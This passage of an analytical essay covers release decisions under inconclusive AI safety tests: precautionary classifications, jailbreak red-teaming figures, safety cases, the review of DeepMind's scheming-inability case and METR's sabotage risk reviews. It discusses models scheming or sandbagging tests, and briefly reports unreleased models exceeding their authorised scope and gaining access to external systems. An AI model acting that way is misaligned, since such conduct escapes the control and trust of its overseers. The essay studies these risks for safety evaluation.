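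OpenAI faced the same question at the Critical level with GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company said on 7 August it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical. Well before release, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests.

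In this case OpenAI was unsure for 25 days before concluding that the model was over the threshold. If the company had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent those days working on a Critical model under weaker protection. The case shows that precautions can give a developer time for further evaluation. The 2025 classifications, which looked permanent, showed this less clearly. A single case is not enough to tell how often such precautions turn out to be necessary.

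### Safeguards need evidence of their own

After a precautionary classification, the argument for release depends on the safeguards instead of on what the model is unable to do. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's safeguards "load-bearing" for the first time with ChatGPT agent, meaning that the safety claim would fail without them.

The decision rule applied earlier to the imaginary model Alder shows how good such safeguards would have to be. Releasing Alder untested had an expected cost of 4.95*B*, and withholding it cost 0.95*B*, where *B* is the benefit lost by withholding a safe model. If safeguards prevent a share *s* of the harm and cost nothing themselves, release is the better choice only if

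4.95*B* × (1 − *s*) < 0.95*B*

This requires *s* to be above about 81%. If Alder first passes one capability test, its chance of being dangerous falls from 5% to 2.6% and the requirement falls to about 62%. An inconclusive capability test can therefore be enough, but only if there is good evidence that the safeguards are strong.

OpenAI claimed that with the agent's safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" in the ways its threat model describes. Its test results supported a weaker claim. When specialists used hard prompts to try to get dangerous biological information, the model's training alone led it to answer safely 87.9% of the time. Two automated filters backed up the model. The first identified 96% of biology-related conversations, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set.

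If these layers failed independently, about 2.4% of hard attempts would get past all of them. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI chose difficult examples, including some that had fooled an earlier version of the filter. It could also be much higher for a skilled attacker, because a trick that fools the model may also fool the filter. OpenAI expects anyone making a weapon to need weeks or months of repeated use, which gives the attacker many attempts but also gives the company more chances to notice and ban the account. Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would work, since a banned user can open another account.

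OpenAI also had 16 biology specialists attack the system. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. Fixing known weaknesses makes the product safer, but as Stein-Perlman observed, it leaves readers unsure how hard a new one would be to find. Measuring that would require another round of attacks on the repaired system.

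Anthropic was more cautious about what its safeguards could do. Before the Opus 4 launch, its red-teaming, including a bug bounty that paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, had found a small number of potentially effective ones. The company said that it had remedies for these, but that no classifier is perfect and it expected people to find more. It planned to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks. It still concluded that its measures made Opus 4 robust to persistent misuse, as ASL-3 required. Such a claim depends on how much red-teaming supports it, which became a public issue with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

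### Judgement in place of saturated tests

When biology tests were inconclusive, Anthropic assumed the worse case. It treated AI research differently. For Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. A model over that threshold would need a written case that identified the most immediate risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

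Some of the tests for this ability were already losing their usefulness in May 2025. In one, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. This test was meant to rule out an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do two to eight hours of software engineering. Anthropic would have considered that checkpoint ruled out if the model's success rate had been below 20%. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33%, and the company declared the test saturated.

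On another set of research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the limit of 0.6. The older Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher, at 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating and suspected that it had tuned the instructions to suit the older model. If so, poor elicitation partly explains Opus 4's low score.

Anthropic also surveyed four of its own researchers, who had each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work. The company would rule out the dangerous ability if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity gain was less than threefold. None of the four thought the model could automate the job.

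Four people is a very small sample. If half of the company's researchers had thought that Opus 4 could do the job, there would still have been a 6% chance that four picked at random would all say no. Sample size mattered little for Opus 4, because the model was also well below the limits on most of the harder tests. It mattered much more for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the benchmarks were no longer conclusive and Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion.

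A survey has advantages over a saturated benchmark. Staff use the model for real work over long periods, so it is less likely to behave as it would in a test, and experienced users are good at getting the most out of it. But the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. A question about replacing a junior colleague is also open to interpretation, and two people who have seen the same performance may answer differently because one imagines better software around the model.

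Later figures from Anthropic are broadly consistent with its judgement on Opus 4.6. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February, when it released Opus 4.6, and 26% in August, still under human supervision. This is weak confirmation, because a model can lead a piece of work without being able to replace a researcher, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The speed of the change matters more for later decisions, because a survey that correctly cleared a model in February would have been a poor guide to a model released in August.

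A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability and instead write the safety argument it would need if the model were over the threshold. Anthropic (2025) did this as an exercise in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4's own misaligned actions. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the release did not depend on the report. METR, an outside organization, reviewed the report. Such an argument depends less on doubtful capability tests, but it relies on evidence about the model's alignment, which is at least as hard to get.

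### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

A developer that writes its own default rule can also change it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the company for releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 when the latest version of its policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That answers the charge of breaking the current policy, but it also means the 2023 promise lasted only until the company revised its policy.

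A much larger revision took effect on 24 February 2026. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

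The argument for this change is that a pause achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model anyway. But if several companies reason this way, and each continues because it expects the others to, none of them will pause, even if they all think the risk is unacceptable. The change also requires a company to judge how far ahead it is, which no safety test can measure.

The new policy also puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and must discuss how a significantly more capable model affects the previous report. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed this way. The summary says that the model had saturated many of the concrete tests and that Anthropic relied on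 judgement calls to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

An overall assessment is a more honest way to use saturated tests than pretending they still show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it also weakens the default. Under the 2025 policy, an unresolved doubt about a threshold had a fixed consequence, which outsiders could check. In an overall assessment, the company decides how much weight to give that doubt among many other considerations.

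### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI responded to a clear adverse test result by shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex had the dangerous ability, and it released the model with more safeguards. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testers had seen the misconduct, so the company did not need a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. It still had to judge whether the tests reflected how the model would behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of test runs with real use suggests that such tests can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI could reasonably hold the model back anyway, since it could fix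 the problem or test further and release the model later.

### What outsiders can tell from a published report

Most people have to judge these decisions from the developer's own report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to make that easier. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological ability, such as whether a report includes the number of questions, the methods testers used to get the model's best performance, and human scores for comparison.

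Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, those for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The companies could improve a good deal by copying each other, because 16 of the 23 criteria used in the overall comparison were partly or fully met by at least one report.

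No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about the model. Anthropic did publish limits for individual tests, but not how it would combine them, which makes the Sonnet 4 decision hard to check. Without that information, a reader cannot tell a test that might have stopped a release from one whose result the company would have explained away.

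Missing details can also make an uninformative result look informative. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the model to select every correct answer and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may have hidden the difference.

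STREAM measures how well a company describes its tests, so a weak test can score highly if the report is thorough. Its first version excludes human uplift trials and red-teaming, so it doesn't cover the weapon-planning trial that was so important in the decision about Opus 4. All three people who scored the reports had helped write the standard, though they showed their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. Their comparison covers only spring 2025, and they thought reports were becoming more detailed.

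Developers have good reasons for some omissions, since a full account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent third party, which could then confirm publicly that the testing followed best practice, so readers would not have to rely on the developer's word.

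## How a safety case handles missing or unfinished evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good one shows where evidence is missing and how much of the argument depends on it. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Alder writes its safety case on launch day, when Alder has failed 25 chemistry tasks and nobody has run the other 15. The developer can handle the missing results in four ways.

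The developer can state an assumption, such as "Alder would also fail the other 15", and give a reason for it. It can record an open defeater, a specific doubt that would invalidate a step in the case if correct. Here, the doubt is that Alder can do at least one of the untested tasks. A named manager can judge the remaining doubt small enough to accept. The developer can also write that Alder "failed every task it attempted" without mentioning the 15 it was not tested on.

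The evidence is the same in every version. In the first three, a reader can challenge the reason, investigate the doubt or ask the manager to explain, but a reader of the last doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

### The Nimrod aircraft

One gap can take several of these forms in turn, as happened with Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed and ignited on a hot duct.

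BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct (H73) was in both.

BAE Systems had therefore recorded the gap, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team signed the work off. So did QinetiQ, the independent adviser, without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable", although nobody had resolved the doubt about it.

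Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft and its use had changed. Engineers fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the air force flew the Nimrod much more heavily from the late 1990s.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He still calls safety cases invaluable, but recommends renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. AI developers have a harder problem in one respect, because engineers could have inspected the Nimrod's duct at any time, whereas nobody yet knows how to get some of the evidence missing for AI models.

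### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and justify each assumption behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. They list three assumptions for a test of an existing model: the testers have found all the relevant routes to harm, failure at the harmless tasks implies failure at the dangerous one, and the testers have brought out the model's abilities. *Safety Cases* includes the same three among its conditions for an argument from inability.

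Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human has considered and that doesn't require the skills tested.

Modest doubts about the assumptions in a list like this add up quickly. If each of the three is 90% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 73%. To be 95% sure of all three, a developer would have to be about 98% sure of each. If any assumption is false, a clean test is no longer good evidence that the model is safe, although the false assumption doesn't itself make the model dangerous.

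Barnett and Thiergart would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would not let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe. They would also have regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. They concede that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule would probably stop much frontier development immediately. Whether that is a flaw depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

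*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out a more flexible scheme, the "Validity Case". A developer would have to back its claim with evidence, people would rely on the claim only as far as the evidence supports it, and outsiders would have an effective way to challenge and correct it. The assessor would decide how much evidence to require based on how severe and reversible an error would be and what the alternatives are. Under this scheme, an unjustified assumption could lead to limits on how people use a model without stopping its development.

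### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out the most systematic method for finding and recording gaps. Applied to Alder, it would work roughly as follows.

The developer starts with a precise claim, in this case that Alder cannot help an untrained person make a nerve agent, and connects it to the evidence through a chain of arguments. Writers may use only five kinds of building block for these arguments, and they must satisfy the conditions for each kind they use.

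Every step also needs a warrant, a reason to think the step is justified. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls these reasons side claims and defines them as additional justification or assumptions that support an argument. For Alder, one side claim would be that anyone who could give useful help with a nerve agent could also do the 40 harmless tasks. Side claims give the developer's assumptions a fixed place in the case, where a reviewer can look for them.

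Next, the developer weighs the evidence by confirmation, which uses the same comparison as the likelihood ratio. The strength of the evidence depends on the claim. Alder's 25 failures are strong evidence that it can't do those 25 tasks, weaker evidence that it can't do the other 15, and even weaker evidence that it can't help a novice.

The developer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its safety argument. It may write a counter-case, a complete argument for the opposite conclusion, to offset its wish to find the model safe. For each defeater, it can produce evidence that the doubt is mistaken, or change the claim or the system so that the doubt no longer matters.

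Some doubts will remain, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the developer must accept them before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts doubts by where they arise. The logic may have a gap, the evidence may be too thin, or a step may be logically valid but unsound in real use. The paper adds doubts about the system's surroundings to these older categories. For example, a customer might connect Alder to a laboratory database that the safety case did not cover.

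Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. This is less than certainty, but far more than most AI developers claim to have.

An older way to express confidence is to count how many of the identified defeaters have been resolved, so a case with 19 of 20 resolved is reported as "19|20". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. For example, a Nimrod safety case with H73 as its only open hazard would have scored very well, but the aircraft would still have caught fire.

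Haddon-Cave also warns about diagrams of claims, arguments and evidence, which Assurance 2.0 uses too. He has seen some that were yards long, and he thinks their complexity gives writers and readers false comfort.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of applying Assurance 2.0 to a real AI safety case and offers advice to future reviewers. In the case, made public in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, so this was not an independent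 trial of the method.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is right, the second only requires showing that one ability is missing.

Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the test results, checked the cited literature and wrote three counter-cases. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on this for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. This offsets a developer's bias, but they were also bound to find faults, so the kind of fault matters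 more than the number.

They rated how strongly the test results supported four claims:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks such stealth in real deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate confirmation |
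| It lacks basic situational awareness in real deployment | Weak confirmation |

The support weakens because DeepMind mainly tested the model in isolation, while employees would use it with tools, memory and access to company information. The reviewers gave no numerical likelihood ratios because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found that weighing the evidence made them examine it properly, but the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

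The first step of the argument had less support than the second. DeepMind assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the assumption, but the reviewers found neither in the paper and offered counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million.

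DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own limit of $1 billion for financial losses. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage reached that limit, though Knight Capital's did not, and one counter-example is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind stated it. Both incidents were accidents, however, so they don't show that someone could cause such losses deliberately without being noticed. A narrower premise about deliberate sabotage might survive, but DeepMind would have to state it and provide evidence for it.

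The reviewers listed 20 logical doubts, called defeaters, and DeepMind had already published half of them. It had acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific to provide much evidence about real sabotage, that the human scores for comparison were few and noisy, and that the model might have done badly on purpose. The reviewers added that DeepMind had assumed, without providing evidence from operations, that its oversight would work. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

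DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the open doubts, but DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Four months is also a long time when the developer is working to improve some of the same abilities, such as the model's understanding of its situation, to make a more useful product.

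How serious these gaps are depends on the purpose of the safety case, and the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or meant it as research. Research papers should list their own weaknesses, but ten acknowledged doubts with no assessment of the risk would be a serious shortcoming in a case used for a release decision. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for release decisions, while praising the case's clarity and noting that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

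One of their counter-cases is that tests of a finished product can never be enough for a decision this serious, and that developers also need evidence about how they build and manage the system. Feakins and colleagues make much the same argument, based on their comparison with aircraft engines.

The review took about four person-months, or about three weeks for six people working full time. That would fit into the five weeks that outside evaluators used to get before a release, but it would leave little time for the developer to respond and for the reviewers to check the responses. A shorter review could still be worthwhile, because the reviewers say that many of their concerns were evident on first reading, particularly to the more experienced members of the team.

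### When an open doubt should block a decision

The rule for releasing a model can be extended to single doubts. In the Alder example, release was the better choice if the chance of danger was below 1%. Suppose the chance is 0.5% if a particular doubt is mistaken and 5% if it is correct. Let *d* be the probability that the doubt is correct. The overall chance of danger is then

0.5% × (1 − *d*) + 5% × *d*

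This is below 1% only if *d* is below about 11%. The developer may therefore leave the doubt open if it is at least 89% sure the doubt is mistaken. Otherwise, it has to resolve the doubt or hold Alder back. But if the doubt could raise the chance of danger only to 0.9%, it should not block the release even if it is almost certainly correct.

Few of the doubts about DeepMind's safety case are quantified, but we can still work out which parts of the case each would undermine if correct. The table covers five of them.

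| Open doubt | What fails if the doubt is correct | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The human scores are few and noisy | The comparison with people, if the model's scores are close to theirs | Testing more people |
| The main claim is broader than the argument | Any use of the case for harm other than scheming | A narrower claim |
| The tests cover the model without its tools and memory | The step from failed tests to inability in real use | Testing the whole system |
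| DeepMind assumed that oversight works | The premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Records of how reviewers and monitoring perform in practice |
| The model may have done badly on purpose | The results for stealth and for situational awareness | Evidence other than test scores |

The first two are easy to fix and need not delay a decision for long. The last is the most serious, because a model that deliberately failed both sets of tests would undermine both parts of DeepMind's argument at once. Otherwise, each part seems to back up the other, since the model is harmless if it lacks either ability.

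The reviewers would allow unresolved doubts in a safety-critical case only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each. This is a reasonable minimum, but it would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because its managers did assess hazard H73 and badly misjudged it.

How a safety case should treat an open doubt also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp starts from DeepMind's safety case but withdraws its premise about oversight. The new case includes a claim about taking the agent down, which faces three challenges about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the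 agent's abilities while the case is in force, and code in products already shipped. Monitoring evidence can help with the first by showing how quickly staff notice and respond to problems. It does little for the third, because switching off the agent does not recall the robots. An open doubt about shipped code should therefore block shipment, even if the company could safely leave it open during internal trials.

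Barrett and colleagues also propose checking that the named person who accepts a safety case understands it. That person would write a statement claiming to understand the decision well enough to make it, and listing what they do not grasp and whether that matters. They would also have to show that they can explain the case, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. An adviser who had read none of the reports, as happened at the Nimrod handover, would almost certainly fail. The idea is new, and nobody has yet tried these checks on real decision-makers.

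### The evidence behind "low risk"

Developers increasingly have to argue that a model will not misuse its abilities, because they can no longer show that it lacks them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This wording is suitably modest, but without a number or a limit to compare it with, readers cannot tell whether an unresolved doubt would change the decision.

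METR, a non-profit evaluator, has given these ratings qualified support. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions.

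METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the automation of AI research. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR (2026) said it would likely have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

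Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report did not contain enough evidence to support it. The later evidence could not have informed the February decision. The lack of public reports is the weaker part of that evidence, since a company that had automated its own research might not announce it. METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff and offer them more finely graded answer choices.

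Agreement between Anthropic and METR carries some weight, because METR takes no payment for its reviews and has seen material that the public has not. But because that material isn't public, most readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly addresses this problem. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, though readers still can't see the redacted material.

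Outside review is not guaranteed either. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and that the trust that could commission an external review of it had not done so.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. METR now proposes to analyse incidents in which a developer's own agents misbehaved, and to examine whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. It would also assess whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. This evidence comes from real work, so it avoids some of the problems of artificial tests, but METR can collect it only if developers agree.

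### Requiring a safety case before training continues

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any company could make a convincing case for much more capable models within a few years. Such a case would have to show that even a hostile state could not steal the model, and that the model is not scheming. If the chance of scheming starts at 20% and the company wants to get it below 0.1%, the odds that the model is not scheming must rise from 4:1 to more than 999:1, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 250. If each body of evidence has a ratio of 5, the company needs four independent ones, whereas one would be enough for a limit of 5%. Most current evidence, however, comes from overlapping tests.

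These researchers also expect a company that couldn't make the safety case to continue anyway. Pausing until it succeeded might take years, and competitors would overtake the company. Its managers could even believe that staying ahead was safer, if they thought their competitors were more reckless.

Companies sometimes pause for narrower reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had gained access to external systems during internal cyber testing. This shows that a leading company will delay training to deal with a specific problem, but it is little evidence that a company would stop for years over a doubt it can't resolve.

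A rule that a company must complete a safety case before a training run continues would take the choice away from its managers, if someone outside the company enforced it. It would also move the decision to a point when less evidence exists, because the case would have to cover a model still in training. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts of a model's abilities. Two are that a model will show some weaker warning ability before it acquires the dangerous one, and that the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice. If the warning ability appears at 100 units of computing power and the dangerous one at 200, a developer who tests at 60 units and then at 240 will miss the warning. More frequent tests would help, but nobody can yet predict the size of the gap, or even whether there is one.

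For the most capable models, a very strict rule would stop training until the science improves, while a looser one could be met with the kind of evidence available now. A company that intends to continue anyway could at least follow Haddon-Cave's advice and write a risk case that includes its own estimate of the danger and its unresolved doubts. Regulators and competitors could act on that information even if the company did not.

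## What a developer may assert on the strength of an unfinished test

A developer can record every open doubt in its safety case and still mislead the public, because most people will read only a sentence or two of the announcement. Suppose the developer of an imaginary model, Alder, has planned 1,000 hours of attacks on the model's safeguards. By launch day, testers have done 400 hours and found no universal jailbreak, and the company wants to mention this in its announcement. Anthropic made a broadly similar claim about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

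What the company may say depends partly on assertion norms, the rules about what a speaker must know or have good reason to believe before stating something as fact. It also depends on what readers will conclude from a statement that is literally true.

### Knowledge, truth and reasonable belief

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should state something as fact only if they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the main arguments for this rule, several of which come from ordinary conversation.

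One argument that people should assert only what they know is that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that by saying dogs bark, the speaker implies that he knows it, which he then denies. "Alder is safe, but we don't know whether it is" would sound as odd in a press release. Another argument is that people can answer almost any statement with "How do you know?", even if the speaker never claimed to know. A speaker who then says "Well, I think so" has retreated to a weaker claim.

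A third argument comes from lotteries. Even if a ticket has only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, many people think it's wrong to tell its owner flatly, before the draw, "Your ticket will lose." Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows the ticket will lose, however probable that is.

This matters for safety claims based on statistics. Under the decision rule discussed earlier, Alder's developer could release the model once the chance that it was dangerous fell to 0.65%, which is 6,500 times the chance that the lottery ticket wins. If Williamson is right, the developer could be justified in releasing Alder at that point but not in announcing that it is safe. It could still say that Alder is very probably safe. Knowledge doesn't require certainty, so a developer that understood why its safeguards work might know that they will hold, but it can't get that understanding from a count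 of hours without a jailbreak.

The usual objection is that Williamson's rule is too strict. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly and has excellent evidence that it is safe, but is wrong because of a flaw nobody could have expected. Many people would say the company did nothing wrong in calling the model safe. Williamson's defenders reply that the company broke the rule but has a good excuse, since it reasonably thought it knew. Critics answer that this creates two senses of "proper" assertion just to save the theory.

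Matthew Weiner proposes that an assertion only has to be true. He points to predictions, which people often make without knowing that they are right. A football coach may say "They'll attack down the left" and nobody complains that he can't know. A claim that safeguards will hold is likewise partly a prediction about attackers. One could reply that predicting is a different act from asserting and has its own rule.

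The main difficulty for Weiner's rule is that a lucky guess satisfies it. A company that ran no tests and announced "Alder is safe" would comply if Alder happened to be safe. Weiner can answer that anyone who wants to say only true things needs evidence, so a duty to have evidence follows from the duty to be truthful. He can also explain the lottery case by saying that "Your ticket will lose" suggests the speaker has inside information. But his rule is of little use on launch day, when nobody can check whether the company has followed it.

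Jennifer Lackey's rule is that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement, even if the speaker doesn't. Her best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence is strong. The teacher doesn't know that evolution happened, because she doesn't believe it, yet she seems right to teach it. But the rule also seems to allow "Your ticket will lose", and even "Alder is safe, but I don't believe it", so Lackey has to explain separately why these sound wrong.

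Lackey's rule is probably the most practical for companies, because outsiders can at least ask what evidence the company had. A press release has no single speaker whose beliefs anyone could check, and the person who wrote it may have no opinion on the model.

The required evidence may also vary with the audience. Sanford Goldberg thinks that asserting something often requires knowing it, but that the standard depends on what everyone in the conversation can take for granted, including how much good information exists on the subject. "Alder's safeguards are holding up" may be acceptable at a meeting of professional testers, who all know how limited such tests are, but not in a press release, because most of its readers don't know this.

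These disagreements make little practical difference for Alder on launch day. The company doesn't know that Alder is safe and can't tell whether saying so would be true. The test doesn't make it reasonable to believe that Alder is safe, either. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 hours without a jailbreak gave a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of a model that met a strict standard over one that attackers would almost certainly break. For 400 hours, the ratio is about 1.1. The company may say "Our testers found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours" under Williamson's, Weiner's and Lackey's norms.

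### How true statements mislead

That sentence can still mislead by what it implies. The philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that people normally expect each other to follow in conversation. A speaker should say only what he believes and has adequate evidence for (Quality), give as much information as the listener needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). Listeners use these expectations to infer meanings beyond the literal words, and Grice called these meanings implicatures.

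In Grice's example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because the professor would otherwise have mentioned a talent for it.

Readers of Alder's announcement will reason in much the same way. They will assume the company mentions the 400 hours because that is long enough to show something important about safety. They will also assume that it has included whatever they most need to know, and so that it isn't leaving out 600 unfinished hours or several near misses.

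A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting the original statement. The company could add, "This is not long enough to show that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker." The literal claim about the 400 hours would still be true, but readers would no longer have a reason to draw the stronger conclusion.

Qualifications work only if readers see them. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported GPT-4o's persuasive abilities. OpenAI scored the model as "Medium" risk, although it only "marginally" crossed the medium threshold in text and was low risk in voice. Samadi points out that the category may spread more easily than the qualification. A reassuring headline would probably also spread more easily than limits stated on page 40 of a system card.

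### When finding nothing is a good reason

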